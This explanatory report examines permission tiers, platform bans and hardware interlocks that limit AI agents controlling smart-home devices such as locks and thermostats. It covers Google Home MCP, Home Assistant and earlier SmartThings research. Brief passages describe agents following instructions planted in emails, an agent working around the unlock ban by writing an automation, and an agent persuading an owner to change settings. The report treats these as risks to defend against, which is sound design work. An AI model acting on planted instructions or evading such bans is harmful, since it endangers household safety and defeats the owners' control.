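# Permission tiers and hardware interlocks for AI agents that control connected devices

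## How an agent's command reaches a physical device

A connected device is a household device that accepts commands over a network, such as a lamp, thermostat, door lock, oven or water valve. People who own several usually run them through a platform, a service such as Google Home, Samsung's SmartThings or the open-source Home Assistant that links devices to phone apps and voice assistants. Commands used to come from a person or from a fixed rule a person had set up, such as switching on the porch light at sunset. They can now also come from an agent, a language-model program that chooses and sends commands itself, through tools its user has given it. Google opened its platform to agents from outside companies in September 2026, after Home Assistant had already done so.

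Permission tiers and hardware safeguards both limit the harm an agent can do. Platforms and agent makers sort device actions into tiers, so that controlling a lamp needs no approval but controlling a lock might. Device makers build in the hardware safeguards, which respond to heat, pressure or the position of a door, regardless of the command. Tracing one request from the agent to the device shows where each limit applies.

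### From a sentence to a motor

Suppose a homeowner at work types to an agent: "Warm the house and let the plumber in."

The model receives that sentence together with a list of tools. Agents commonly get such lists through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and using outside tools and data. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a definition of its inputs, and the model chooses among the tools based on how it interprets the request. Here it will probably produce two calls, one setting the thermostat to perhaps 21 °C and one unlocking the front door. Both calls involve guesses, because the owner named no temperature and "let the plumber in" presumably means when the plumber arrives, which may be three hours from now. The model can also decline or ask for clarification. It has only the text to go by, and the text doesn't show who typed it.

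The program around the model, called the client in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), then sends the calls and can ask the user first. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers this step, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and that they show the user the inputs before sending them. These recommendations all use the word "should", so a client that never asks still conforms. According to Home Assistant's setup guide, *Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic's agent Claude asks before calling any tools. A client can identify the account logged in to the agent's service, but not the person holding the phone.

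The calls next reach the MCP server, which the platform runs. The specification is stricter at this step and says servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The server receives the client software's name and a credential, which it can trace to the sign-in where the owner authorised the agent. The name is weaker evidence because the client fills it in. Still, this step is the best placed to tell an agent from its owner, because a call through the MCP server comes from agent software and a tap in the platform's own app does not. The server can leave a tool off the agent's list, refuse a call, or request more input before continuing.

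Whether the agent can let the plumber in depends on the platform. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google blocks outside agents from unlocking doors, so there the agent can heat the house but can't let the plumber in. Home Assistant leaves the choice to the owner, and by default it offers an agent every set of tools, including one that can perform any action. With those settings, the agent could unlock the door if the client let the call through.

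A refusal at this step goes back to the model. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass on errors such as an out-of-range value so that the model can correct itself and try again. If the agent requests 35 °C and the server's ceiling is 30 °C, its next call may well request 30 °C. This is useful when the first figure was a mistake, but it also means the house may be heated to the ceiling, so whoever sets the ceiling should choose a temperature that is safe to run at.

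An agent's command may also reach a device by more than one route. In *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, Shivam describes two. Google's own assistant, Gemini, goes directly through Google Home, while outside agents go through the MCP server and then Google Home. A limit that exists only in the MCP server therefore applies only to outside agents.

For many products, the platform sends the command to the manufacturer's servers, which pass it on to the device. Google's *Implement an OAuth 2.0 server* describes how a user links a Google account to an account with the manufacturer. The manufacturer uses this link to identify the user behind a command, and each command carries an access token for the linked account. Google also expects manufacturers to let several Google users link to one manufacturer account, so the token may represent a whole household.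 The manufacturer can respond to a command by requiring secondary user verification, such as a spoken PIN, and Google will not certify an integration that unlocks doors without it. Other devices receive commands over the home network through Matter, the industry standard that lets devices and controllers of different brands work together. Each Matter device stores an access control list that specifies what each controller may do.

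The command then reaches the device's firmware, the program stored on its own chips. Firmware typically checks that the message comes from a paired controller or server, that the device supports the command, and that any value is within range. By this point, the message contains very little information about who issued the command. The thermostat receives the number 21 from its paired controller, just as it would if the owner had turned a dial on a phone screen.

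After the firmware, the command reaches the machinery. The thermostat signals for heat, and the heater's own controls determine whether it fires. The lock's electronics power a small motor that draws back the bolt, unless the battery is flat or the bolt is jammed against a warped frame. No information about who issued the command reaches this level, but information about the physical situation is better here than anywhere upstream. A sensor on the heater measures the water temperature, while the model that sent the command has at most a reported reading.

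### Permission tiers and built-in controls

A permission tier is a set of device actions governed by the same rule. In the first tier, an agent may act unattended, and the usual example is turning on a lamp. In the second, the agent needs confirmation, which means a person must approve the specific action before it runs. For example, the agent proposes opening the garage door, and the owner approves the proposal on their phone. The third tier contains actions an agent may not take at all, such as unlocking a door through Google's MCP server.

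Confirmation is narrower than the authorisation that owners give at setup. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* explains that an agent cannot connect to Google Home without the user's explicit permission. That permission stays in force and covers future commands that the user has not yet seen.

Requiring approval for every tool call would make an agent unusable. *SemaClaw* (2026) makes this point and builds it into the design of its framework for personal agents.

 

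The framework therefore lets tools that work inside the agent's own environment, such as memory retrieval, run freely, but by default it requires consent for each call to a tool that reaches outside. This division is awkward in a home, where the owner gets the same prompt for a lamp as for a front door because both are outside the agent's environment.

Other schemes grade actions by what they do. The permission tree in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) puts changing the thermostat and switching lights under device control, and unlocking a door in a separate branch for physical security. The plumber request would need a permission from both branches. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026), a review of home systems built on language models, proposes a longer scale, from ordinary queries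 through lighting and air conditioning to camera analysis, door locks and high-risk alerts, with stronger confirmation at the higher levels.

Google's *Secondary User Verification* lists three levels: no challenge, a yes-or-no confirmation, and a PIN. Google advises against relying on the yes-or-no confirmation for security devices. The level can depend on the country as well as the action. In Japan, Google requires a yes-or-no confirmation before a command changes an air conditioner's temperature setting, but it does not list this requirement for other countries.

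An operating control runs a device in normal use. An agent that changes the set temperature on a room thermostat is using an operating control, just as a person would. A protective control prevents a hazard when something else has failed. For example, a water heater's over-temperature cut-off stops the heating if the thermostat sticks on. An interlock prevents a dangerous action until a physical condition is met, such as a microwave oven's door being shut before it can run. Confirmation depends on someone reading a prompt and judging it well. The water heater's cut-off and the microwave's door switch act without anyone's judgement, but they cover only the hazards their designers had in mind.

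### Why device actions need grading

Errors in the two halves of the plumber request would have very different consequences, and so would errors in opposite commands to a single device. In *Tyche*, Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) built a permission scheme for SmartThings around this asymmetry. Unlocking a door could let in a burglar, while locking it could shut someone out. Turning an oven on could start a fire, while turning it off could leave dinner uncooked. A permission that covers "the lock" grants both commands.

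To find out how people grade such actions, Rahmati and colleagues had three security researchers rate 146 SmartThings operations across 61 types of device. They also recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate operations on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "would not allow". Half of the recruits saw a bare description of each operation and half also saw a way in which it could be misused. After the removal of random clickers, 210 sets of answers remained. A clustering algorithm then divided each group's average scores into three bands:

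| Raters | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researchers | 62 | 58 | 26 |
| Users shown a misuse scenario | 20 | 57 | 69 |
| Users shown a description only | 19 | 45 | 82 |

Rahmati and colleagues stress how well the groups agreed, with a correlation of 0.75 between the researchers and the users who saw misuse scenarios, and 0.6 between the researchers and those who saw only descriptions. These correlations measure agreement about which operations are worse than others, but a tier also needs a cut-off. A platform that followed the users who saw only descriptions would put about three times as many operations in its top tier as one that followed the researchers. Part of this gap arises because the algorithm set a separate cut-off for each group (2.84 out of 5 for the researchers, 2.43 for those users).

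Both the "on" and "off" commands for a switch also fell in the high-risk band. Switching off can cut power to a refrigerator or life support, so the results count against a simple rule that treats "off" as safe and "on" as dangerous. Reading a device's state can be risky too. Checking whether a door is locked ranked as riskier than locking it, because of concern that an app could publish when the door is open.

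Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An agent that unlocks the wrong door can lock it again, but that does not recover anything stolen in the meantime. Closing a valve does not undo the damage to a flooded kitchen. An overheated living room usually cools down on its own, and actions whose effects reverse themselves are better candidates for an agent to take unattended.

The risk of a command depends on who is in the room. Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that a lockout that annoys an adult may be serious for a very young or elderly person, but all their raters were adults. Their risk levels are also fixed, while the real hazard changes from hour to hour. A platform may record a smart plug only as a switch, with no data on whether it powers a lamp or a space heater, or whether a child is asleep beside it. A tier assigned to "switch on" is therefore a guess about a typical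 room, and it does the most harm in rooms that differ most from the typical one.

### How a wrong command arises

Some errors happen before the model starts reasoning. If a microphone in a noisy kitchen misses the "don't" in "don't open the garage", the garage could still open even though every later step works correctly.

The model can also misinterpret a correct sentence. Zhou describes a test in which small language models running on local hardware for Home Assistant were roughly 80 to 86 percent accurate on noisy and out-of-domain instructions. HomeBench, another test in the same review, gave 13 models valid and invalid commands for one or several devices, and failures were widespread on invalid commands that involved several devices at once. Both tests date from 2025, and HomeBench ran in a simulated home, so neither is much of a guide to how often the strongest current agents make mistakes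 in real homes. Google evidently does not consider the problem solved, since its setup guide, which Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

A wrong command can also be deliberate, as when a thief uses a stolen account to sign in as the owner. The credentials that the platform and the manufacturer check are genuine. Finally, an agent may read an email or web page in which somebody has planted instructions, and follow them as if they came from its user.

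No single safeguard handles all of these. A range check stops a request for 210 °C where the owner meant 21, but not an unlock command sent at the wrong hour. Confirmation should catch a misheard request if the owner reads the prompt. It does little against a thief who controls the account, because he receives the prompt himself, but a PIN he doesn't have would still help. The over-temperature cut-off works equally well against all four causes, but only for overheating.

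### Four questions for each safeguard

The same questions are worth asking about any limit on an agent's commands, whether it is a rule in a platform's policy or a switch behind an oven door.

Who sets it? Google barred unlocking for every home that connects an outside agent, whereas a Home Assistant owner decides which tools to offer.

A prompt in the client protects only against commands that pass through that client, while a limit in the device applies to every command the device receives, whatever its route.

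The platform can often tell whether a command came from an agent or the owner, but the firmware usually cannot. A cut-off doesn't need to, but a safeguard that treats everyone alike cannot be stricter with software than with a person standing at the appliance.

An administrator can remotely switch off a safeguard that is only a Home Assistant setting, and an agent with broad enough access might be able to change some settings too. No network command can disable a mechanical safeguard inside a heater, but a person who finds it a nuisance can.

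## SmartThings apps with more access than they needed

Before agents, the outside programs that controlled people's homes were mostly small apps, and in 2015 Samsung's SmartThings had more of them than any rival platform. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 of these apps and found that more than half had access they did not use. Security researchers use the term "overprivilege" for access beyond what a program's task needs. For example, an app that locked the front door at night could also unlock it, because its developer could not request permission to lock alone.

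### How a locking app came to hold "unlock"

A SmartThings app of that period was a short program running on the company's servers. It reached each device through a device handler, software that represented the physical lock or lamp. To control a device, a developer had to request a capability, a bundle of commands and readings. The lock capability contained two commands, lock and unlock, and one reading, whether the door was locked.

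An app that locks the front door at eleven every night only sends the "lock" command. Its developer still has to request the lock capability, which also includes "unlock", because SmartThings offers nothing smaller. When the owner installs the app, SmartThings lists the devices that support this capability, and the owner picks the front door lock. The app can then unlock the door as well.

The night-time app also got more than the lock capability, because once the owner had picked a device, an app could use every capability that the device's handler supported. The standard handler for locks using Z-Wave, a home radio protocol, supported seven, including the battery level and keypad entry codes. The night-time app could therefore add a new entry code. An app whose developer had requested only the battery level could do the same if the owner picked the lock as one of the devices whose batteries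 it should monitor. Access to codes is arguably worse than access to "unlock", because a code keeps working after the owner has removed the app.

The owner had little chance of noticing the excess access, because the installation screen listed compatible devices but not the capabilities the app had requested. Those capabilities determined which devices appeared on the list, but didn't limit what the app could do with a device once the owner had selected it.

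### Measuring the unused access

The SmartThings store had 521 apps in July 2015. Fernandes and colleagues downloaded the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers. The other 22 apps were available only in compiled form. To get a full list of what each capability contained, they queried SmartThings' own compiling system about all 64 capabilities and found 93 commands, while the official documentation covered 66.

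Their tool read each app's source code and subtracted the commands and readings it used from those its capabilities included. For the night-time app, the sum looks like this:

{lock, unlock, lock status} − {lock} = {unlock, lock status}

An app counted as overprivileged if it had any access it did not use. Broad capabilities left 276 apps (55 percent) with commands or readings they did not use. Access to whole devices gave 213 apps (43 percent) entire capabilities they did not use. An app could be in both groups, so the two figures can't be added. The 213 is a minimum because an app's real access depended on which devices its owner had, and the researchers assumed the device handlers with the fewest capabilities.

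The 55 percent figure counts apps, so it is a poor measure of danger. An app that only switches on a lamp but could also check whether it is on counts as much as one that only locks a door but could also unlock it. The cause is worrying, though, because a SmartThings developer could understand the system perfectly and still end up with an overprivileged app. An earlier study of Android phones had found about a third of 940 apps overprivileged, but one main reason there was that developers were confused.

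The code in 68 apps relied on the extra access, using commands from capabilities that the developer had never requested, often for innocent reasons. One app switched on a Sonos speaker and played a track when somebody opened the door, although its developer had requested only the music player capability. Requesting the switch capability too would have made the owner pick the same speaker twice from identical screens. Fernandes and colleagues feared that such apps would make overprivilege harder to remove, because tightening the rules would break them.

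The researchers also built four demonstration attacks, two of which used overprivilege. In one, an existing app that offered only locking and unlocking added a new entry code to a lock. In the other, a test app that requested only battery levels obtained entry codes as the owner set them. The remaining two attacks set off a false carbon monoxide alarm and stopped a "vacation mode" that makes an empty house look occupied. These relied on forged messages between apps, so narrower capabilities would not have prevented them.

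The battery attack works only if people install the app and select their lock. Fernandes and colleagues showed the installation screens to 22 SmartThings owners without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested in the app and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, but only three thought it could send the lock's codes to somebody else. All 22 said they would be upset if it did. The survey was small and asked about a hypothetical app. The participants were enthusiasts, and more than half had over six years of professional programming experience, so less technical owners would probably not have recognized the risk more often.

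### What SmartThings changed

Fernandes and colleagues reported the problems to SmartThings in December 2015. In April 2016 the company's security team replied that it was reviewing new and existing apps, and that it would use "administrative means" to limit access to what each action needed. In practice, those means were documentation and manual code review.

When the study came out, SmartThings responded with a public statement, *SmartThings Platform Security*. In it, Alex wrote on the company's behalf that the vulnerabilities had not affected any customers, and credited the approval process for apps. SmartThings had given developers new guidance, and would now let outside services install an app through their sign-in process only if the app had passed a source code review. This rule did not apply to code that owners pasted into their own accounts, which was a popular way to get apps. SmartThings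 also promised changes to the platform itself but gave no date.

Forum members who replied to Alex disagreed about whether finer permissions would help. One pointed out that some apps have a good reason to control nearly everything, such as a dashboard with a button for each device, and that an owner faced with dozens of permission boxes would tick them all. The same person compared giving an app access to your lock to giving a neighbour your key. SmartThings had reviewed the app at length, but it didn't monitor what the app did once installed. Another member answered that there had to be a middle ground, and that an arbitrary app should not be able to disarm the security system.

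SmartThings eventually retired the apps. Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced the end of all apps written in Groovy, the language of the apps in the study, and cited speed and reliability as benefits of the replacement. SmartThings scheduled the final shutdown for 31 December 2022. Fernandes and colleagues had warned that a platform's basic design is hard to change once many apps depend on it, and the replies to SmartThings' *Groovy SmartApp Shutdown* support this. In those replies, landlords with guests about to check in complained of losing an app that managed door codes for their rental homes.

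The newer system fixes some of the old problems. According to SmartThings' *API Access App Setup*, the current guide for developers of outside apps, an app needs a separate permission to change a home's mode, such as "home" or "away". In 2016, any app could change it. An app can also get permission to read whether the security system is armed, but the guide lists no permission for changing that. Device permissions allow an app to read, edit or execute commands in general, on either particular devices or all of them. No listed permission separates locking from unlocking, so an app that can execute commands on the front door lock can presumably do both.

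### Tyche's permissions by risk

Fernandes and colleagues had suggested grouping commands by risk, and two of them developed the idea with Rahmati in Tyche. Tyche keeps the existing capabilities and adds a risk level to each request. The developer of the night-time app requests medium-risk access to the lock, which includes "lock" but not "unlock". The levels are cumulative, so an app with high-risk access to a device also gets its medium-risk and low-risk operations. Rahmati and colleagues decided against a separate permission for every command, though it would have been simpler, because they expected owners to tire of so many decisions and make poor ones.

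Rahmati and colleagues set the levels by grouping the three security researchers' average ratings of the 146 operations. They used k-means clustering, which divides numbers into a chosen number of groups so that each number is close to its group's average. They chose three groups because they thought ten or fifteen levels would overwhelm people. They used the ratings from Mechanical Turk to check the researchers' judgement. Each recruit rated only half of the operations, to limit fatigue. Some recruits read misuse scenarios, for example that an app could leave a space heater on long enough to start a fire.

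SmartThings' own software was closed, so Rahmati and colleagues could not add risk levels to the platform and had to put them into the apps:

1. The developer adds a line above each permission request, such as "lowRiskRequest", to state the risk level. If the line is missing, the app does not compile.
2. A modified compiler inserts a check before every operation on a device. The check looks the operation up in the table of risk ratings and blocks it if its level is higher than the one requested.
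3. The compiler also adds a notice that shows the owner the app's risk levels at installation.

This protects only against apps that have gone through the modified compiler. A platform could run the same check itself and cover every app.

Rahmati and colleagues tried the scheme on three existing apps:

| App | Task | Commands before | Commands under Tyche |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockDown | Lock the doors after a set time | Lock, unlock | Lock |
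| SmokeProtector | Sound a siren when there is smoke | Siren, strobe, both, off | Siren, strobe, both |
| EnergySaver | Switch devices off when the home uses too much power | On, off | On, off |

The paper reports that the apps still worked with 60 percent less access to high-risk operations. This figure seems to come from the paper's tables. Before the change, the three apps could reach five high-risk operations: unlocking the door, reading the lock's status, silencing the siren, switching devices on, and switching them off. Afterwards they could reach two, both through EnergySaver. The sample is so small that adding one more app like EnergySaver would cut the reduction from 60 to 43 percent.

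EnergySaver needs only the "off" command, but under Tyche it also keeps "on" because both are high-risk. Rahmati and colleagues accept that the app is still overprivileged, but say that Tyche at least tells the owner the app is risky.

Under Tyche, LockDown can send the lock command but can't check whether the bolt moved, because reading the lock's status is high-risk. Unlocking is also high-risk, so an owner who grants the access needed for that check also lets the app unlock the door. The check isn't worth that risk in an app whose whole purpose is to keep the door locked.

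The evaluation also does not show whether people would make better decisions with Tyche. The survey measured how worried participants were about each operation, but did not ask them to decide whether to install an app. The prototype used colour coding and a second confirmation for high-risk permissions, but Rahmati and colleagues left user testing of these features to later work.

### One rating for every home

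An average can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose 80 out of 100 people rate an operation 1, "not concerned", and the other 20 rate it 5, "would not allow". The average is 1.8, which counts as low risk under the cut-offs for the researchers and both groups of users. Yet the 20 people who would not allow the operation may have good reasons to do with who lives in their home.

Only three researchers rated each operation, so if one of them changes a rating by a single point, the average moves by a third of a point. That could easily push an operation near a cut-off into another level.

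Rahmati and colleagues respond to differences between households by arguing that Tyche never makes an app riskier than it already was. This is true of the app's access, since Tyche only removes operations, but its risk labels may change how owners behave. Someone who would have hesitated over an unlabelled request might approve one marked "low risk", even though the label reflects other people's homes.

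Smart plugs are harder still, because Tyche gives "on" the same high rating whatever the plug powers. That rating is sensible for a heater but is a false warning for a lamp, so a home with fifteen lamps on smart plugs would have fifteen false warnings.

Fernandes and colleagues had anticipated this. They noted that switching a light bulb on and off is less risky than doing the same to an alarm, and suggested collecting ratings from users, device manufacturers and the platform. The owner could label each plug with what it powers, so that the platform can set the level from the label, but the label would be wrong once somebody swapped a lamp for a heater. Rahmati and colleagues point to access control research that adjusts permissions as the estimated risk changes, and leave applying it to homes for future work.

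### What changes when the program is an agent

Overprivilege is a bigger problem for agents than it was for the apps in the 2016 study. Those apps had fixed code, so an app that never sent "unlock" would start sending it only if its developer was malicious or an attacker took control of it. Its extra access mostly went unused. An agent chooses its commands while it runs, so if it has access to "unlock", it may send the command simply because it misunderstood a request.

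Excess access is also harder to measure in an agent. Fernandes and colleagues could subtract the commands an app used from the commands it had access to, but an agent has no fixed list of commands it uses, because its owner might ask it to lock the doors one night and let a plumber in the next day. Reviewing source code, SmartThings' main remedy, has the same problem, because the code around a language model does not show which commands the model will issue.

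Tyche's check on each operation carries over better, since it works the same way however the program arrived at the command. An agent with medium-risk access to the lock could lock the door on Monday but not unlock it on Tuesday. To handle Tuesday's request, the owner would need a rule that makes each high-risk command wait for confirmation, which Tyche does not have. Rahmati and colleagues considered asking for permission when an app first uses a sensitive operation, as smartphones do, but noted that a SmartThings hub has no screen and that the owner's phone may not be there when the app asks. These problems matter less for an agent already talking with its owner, but they still apply to one that runs overnight.

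Some newer permission schemes for agents make a similar distinction. For example, the permission tree in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* separates unlocking a door from ordinary device control. The permissions SmartThings now lists for outside apps do not separate unlocking from other commands for the same lock. Anyone who connects an agent to the platform through such an app would have to block "unlock" in the app's own code, which would not stop commands sent by another route.

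## Google Home and Home Assistant open to outside agents

Google introduced its block on unlocking with Home MCP, an MCP server it opened to early access on 16 September 2026. Home Assistant has a similar server but leaves the owner to set nearly every limit, and a new installation starts with almost none.

### What Home MCP gives an agent

Any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol can connect to Google Home. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent* that Google names Claude, its own coding tool Antigravity, and the agents Hermes and OpenClaw. Shivam also lists ChatGPT. For now, the owner needs a US subscription to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month or $200 a year, according to Digital Trends.

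The owner also has to complete several setup steps. According to Constantin, they create a project in Google Cloud, the company's developer service, and turn on the programming interface for Google Home. They then configure the consent screen on which they will later approve the agent, obtain an ID and a secret for it, and publish the result as an app.

This means the owner both fills in the request and approves it, whereas an ordinary consent screen shows a user what another company wants. But Google suggests that owners ask the agent to do the configuration, and supplies a prompt for it. The agent still cannot connect until the owner authorises it, but the owner may be approving settings that the agent chose.

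The AI Central blog post *Agents At The Door* lists four kinds of access. An agent can list the rooms and devices in the home, read their current state, send commands with values such as a temperature, and search past events. Early testers used the event search heavily. Google's examples include a parent who asks what the children did when they got home from school and receives the camera clips, and an owner who asks how many loads of laundry the household ran in a week. Agents can also speak through the speakers and build a dashboard to replace the one in Google's app.

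An agent can learn a lot about a household from read access alone. If it can count laundry loads from the event history, it can probably also work out when the house is usually empty. Digital Trends suggests asking an agent whether the home is secure. To answer, the agent would have to read the state of the locks, which the people who rated operations for Tyche considered riskier than locking the door. According to AI Central, Google gives an agent the names that Nest cameras attach to familiar faces only if a manager of the household authorises this separately.

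Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* reports experts' warnings that MCP has serious security flaws, such as not requiring servers to authenticate anyone. Home MCP requires a sign-in, so this flaw should not give a stranger's agent access to the home. But the sign-in does not limit what an authorised agent does with a week of camera summaries once it has them.

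### How far the ban on unlocking extends

Xataka reports in *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa* that Google says Home MCP applies rate limits and prohibits sensitive actions such as unlocking doors. The words "such as" suggest that other actions are prohibited too, but Shivam and Digital Trends also mention only unlocking, so it is unclear whether an agent may open a garage door, disarm an alarm, start an oven or open a water valve.

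This matters most for the garage. Many houses have a door between the garage and the kitchen that people often leave unlocked, so a rule that covered door locks but not the garage door would leave the weaker entrance unprotected. A careful owner should assume that Google allows anything it has not said it forbids.

According to AI Central, the ban on unlocking holds regardless of any other permission, so an owner cannot waive it, even if an agent persuades them to change their settings.

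Rate limits cap how many calls an agent can make in a given time, but the reports on Home MCP don't include the figure. A cap would help with an agent that is stuck in a loop, switching a heat pump on and off every few seconds, or one that is copying months of event history in a single night. It would not stop a single bad command, such as one that opens a valve.

Home MCP also does not yet let agents create automations, the fixed rules that a platform runs by itself, according to AI Central. This works as a safety limit, though not a deliberate one, since Google apparently plans to add the feature in a later update. The server can reject a command that an agent sends, but an automation runs inside the platform, perhaps months after the agent wrote it and after the owner has disconnected the agent. If Google adds automations, it will have to check what each one does as well as what each call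 does, or an agent could get around the ban on unlocking by writing an automation that unlocks the door.

Google's own assistant gives a rough idea of how the company sorts devices. In its help page for the Gemini mobile app, Google lists the types of device that the app can control:

- lights, outlets and switches
- air conditioners, thermostats, heaters and fans
- curtains, blinds and shutters
- televisions and speakers
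- other devices, such as washers, coffee makers and vacuums

The list omits locks, gates and garage doors. This is weaker than a ban, because the list only gives examples and may not be complete. Still, it follows the same division as Home MCP, which separates entry to the house from nearly everything else. Heaters, outlets and coffee makers are grouped with lamps even though any of them could start a fire, so the division does not follow fire risk.

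The Gemini app's access also extends to devices the owner adds later. If someone connects the app when they own only lamps and then adds a space heater, the app gets access to the heater without a new approval.

### Home Assistant's two sets of tools

Home Assistant groups the tools it offers to agents into sets, two of which are built in. The Device control set can read and operate only the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. In Home Assistant, an entity is a single sensor or control, so one appliance may have several. The other set, also called Home Assistant, can read every entity, log and history, reload the software that connects each brand of device, and perform any action. Only administrators' accounts can use it.

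Shivam says that Google sets the restrictions itself, while Home Assistant's users choose which entities to expose. This is true of Device control, but Home Assistant states that a newly set-up server offers all sets of tools at its main address, and the exposure list does not restrict the second set. An owner could leave the front door lock off the list, connect an agent at the main address, and still give it a tool that can unlock the door.

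The arrangement that Shivam describes is easy enough to create. Each set also has its own address, and the one for Device control works with an ordinary account. An agent that signs in there with such an account is offered only the exposed entities, and the account could not use the broader set even if the agent found its address.

Owners can also make the main address read-only, which removes the tools that change anything. This option is off by default and does not affect the addresses for individual sets. If an owner turns it on and later gives the agent the Device control address, the agent can control devices again. The option also applies to all devices at once, so an owner cannot use it to let an agent switch the lamps but only read the lock.

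Home Assistant turns on the option to expose everything by default for new users, but left it off for people who set up the server before the option existed, so that their agents kept the tools already selected. As a result, newcomers, who know the settings least, give their agents the widest access by default.

Even the narrower set presumably has the problem that Fernandes and colleagues found in SmartThings, since an owner who exposes a lock exposes both locking and unlocking. Voice assistants use the same list, so an owner who wants to lock the door by voice must also give the agent access to the lock.

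The client is responsible for asking for confirmation, and a Claude user can end the prompts for a tool by choosing to always allow it. This may be a reasonable trade-off with Device control, but it is a poor one with the broader set, which has a general tool for calling actions that can open a lock as well as switch on a lamp. After the tenth prompt about a lamp, an owner might well choose "always allow", and would then have approved unlocking doors without ever being asked about it.

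Such a powerful set is useful for setup and repairs. Xataka cites Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, who used Claude to set up Home Assistant and said that it easily handled troubleshooting, automations and the design of a dashboard. To find out why a sensor has stopped responding, an agent needs the logs as well as the sensor's last reading. But most households do this kind of work only occasionally, while they switch on lamps every day. An owner could connect an agent to the broad set for repairs and to Device control the rest of the time, but Home Assistant leaves owners to come up with that arrangement themselves.

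### Who should draw the line

The best argument for Google's approach is that it requires nothing from the owner. Most people never open their settings, so a limit they have to switch on protects only those who already knew about the risk. The ban also works when the model has been fooled. If an agent reads an email with planted instructions and tries to unlock the door, the server blocks the command.

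Little of the professional advice on running these servers suits a household. The US National Security Agency published guidance in June that named planted instructions and uncontrolled automated actions as main concerns, AI Central reports. The agency recommended vetting, separating systems by level of trust, and filtering outgoing connections. A company can assign someone to do this, but a family with a thermostat and two cameras won't, so any protection they get has to come from the platform.

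For now, though, people using Home MCP have to create a cloud project and publish an app, so they are willing to open settings. The ban will matter more when connecting an agent takes one tap. It may already matter for people who let the agent do the setup, because they can finish it without understanding what they have connected.

Home Assistant's approach relies on the owner's knowledge of the home, which the platform lacks. The owner knows which plug powers the fish tank, whether a toddler can reach the oven, and that a relative with limited mobility can't easily get to the front door when a carer arrives. Google's ban on unlocking applies to every home, so Google cannot make an exception for that relative, even though unlocking the door is one of the most useful things an agent could do for them.

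Google could have chosen an option between the two. It already accepts remote unlocking from manufacturers that ask for a PIN, so it does not consider the action too dangerous in itself. An MCP server can request more input before it carries out a call, and a request to unlock the door could trigger a prompt in Google's own app. The prompt would have to appear there because the agent would learn the PIN if the owner typed it into their conversation.

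On balance, it seems best for a platform to ban the most serious actions by default but let an owner lift the ban for one lock, after a warning and an identity check. Home Assistant could move towards this by offering newcomers only Device control, and owners could turn back on anything this removed.

### Alexa+, SmartThings and Apple Home

Amazon, Samsung and Apple build home control around their own assistants. Shivam describes Alexa+ as the main agent through which Amazon wants people to run their homes, whereas Google also offers a control interface to outside agents. Samsung spreads AI across its appliances, its assistant Bixby and SmartThings. Apple's Siri and Apple Intelligence work through the Home app, whose new features mostly describe and search camera recordings.

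A company that makes both the agent and the platform can train or instruct the assistant not to unlock doors, or it can have the platform refuse the command. The two look the same from outside until the assistant makes a mistake, and then only the platform's refusal keeps the door locked. Shivam's comparison does not give the three companies' rules for locks, ovens or alarms, so it can't show which companies bar an action outright and which ask for confirmation. SmartThings' permissions for outside apps do not single out unlocking.

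Alexa+ also shows why the limit has to apply to the command rather than the request. When a user says the room is too hot, the assistant can turn on the air conditioner. The user named no device, so a filter could not have determined the tier from the sentence alone. Amazon says the assistant also uses who is speaking, where in the home they are, what they usually do and the time of day. That should improve its guesses, but the same sentence can then produce different commands on different evenings.

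### Six commands on a published scale

Zhou's review proposed grading home actions from ordinary queries up to door locks and high-risk alerts, a finer division than allowed or barred. The table places six commands on that scale and compares them with the reports on Home MCP.

| Command | Place on Zhou's scale | Under Home MCP |
|---|---|---|
| "How many loads of laundry did we run last week?" | Ordinary query | Allowed |
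| "Dim the living-room lamps." | Lighting | Allowed |
| "Set the air conditioner to 23 °C." | Air conditioning | Allowed |
| "What did the children do when they got home?" | Camera analysis | Allowed, with separate authorisation for familiar faces |
| "Unlock the front door for the plumber." | Door locks | Barred |
| "Turn the heating off while we're away." | Closest to air conditioning | Allowed |

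The agent only has to read data to answer the questions about the laundry and the children, so a rule that divided actions into reading and controlling would treat them alike. Zhou's scale puts the question about the children well above the one about laundry. That seems right, because a wrong answer about laundry is trivial, while footage of children is sensitive even when the agent summarizes it accurately.

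The scale is less precise about door locks than Google's ban. It grades them as a type of device, so an agent would need the same strong confirmation to lock a door as to unlock it. Google's ban applies specifically to unlocking, so an agent can presumably still lock the door.

The heating command fits the scale badly. It controls the temperature, so it belongs near the low-ranked air conditioner, and *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* would also put it with the lights, under device control. In May the command would bother nobody. During a week's absence in January, the pipes could freeze and burst, flooding the house. If "we" doesn't include a grandmother who is staying behind, the cold could harm her, which could be much worse than a burglary.

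Turning down the heating before a trip can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the weather, the length of the trip and who is still at home. An agent may know some of this from a calendar or a forecast, but a table of device types contains none of it. Limiting the temperatures an agent can set would work better than moving the thermostat to a higher tier. The owner could let an agent set the thermostat between 15 and 23 °C without asking, and require confirmation for anything lower or for switching the heating off. Home Assistant's exposure list can't express such a rule, because the owner can only expose the thermostat or leave it out.

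## Access control in the Matter standard

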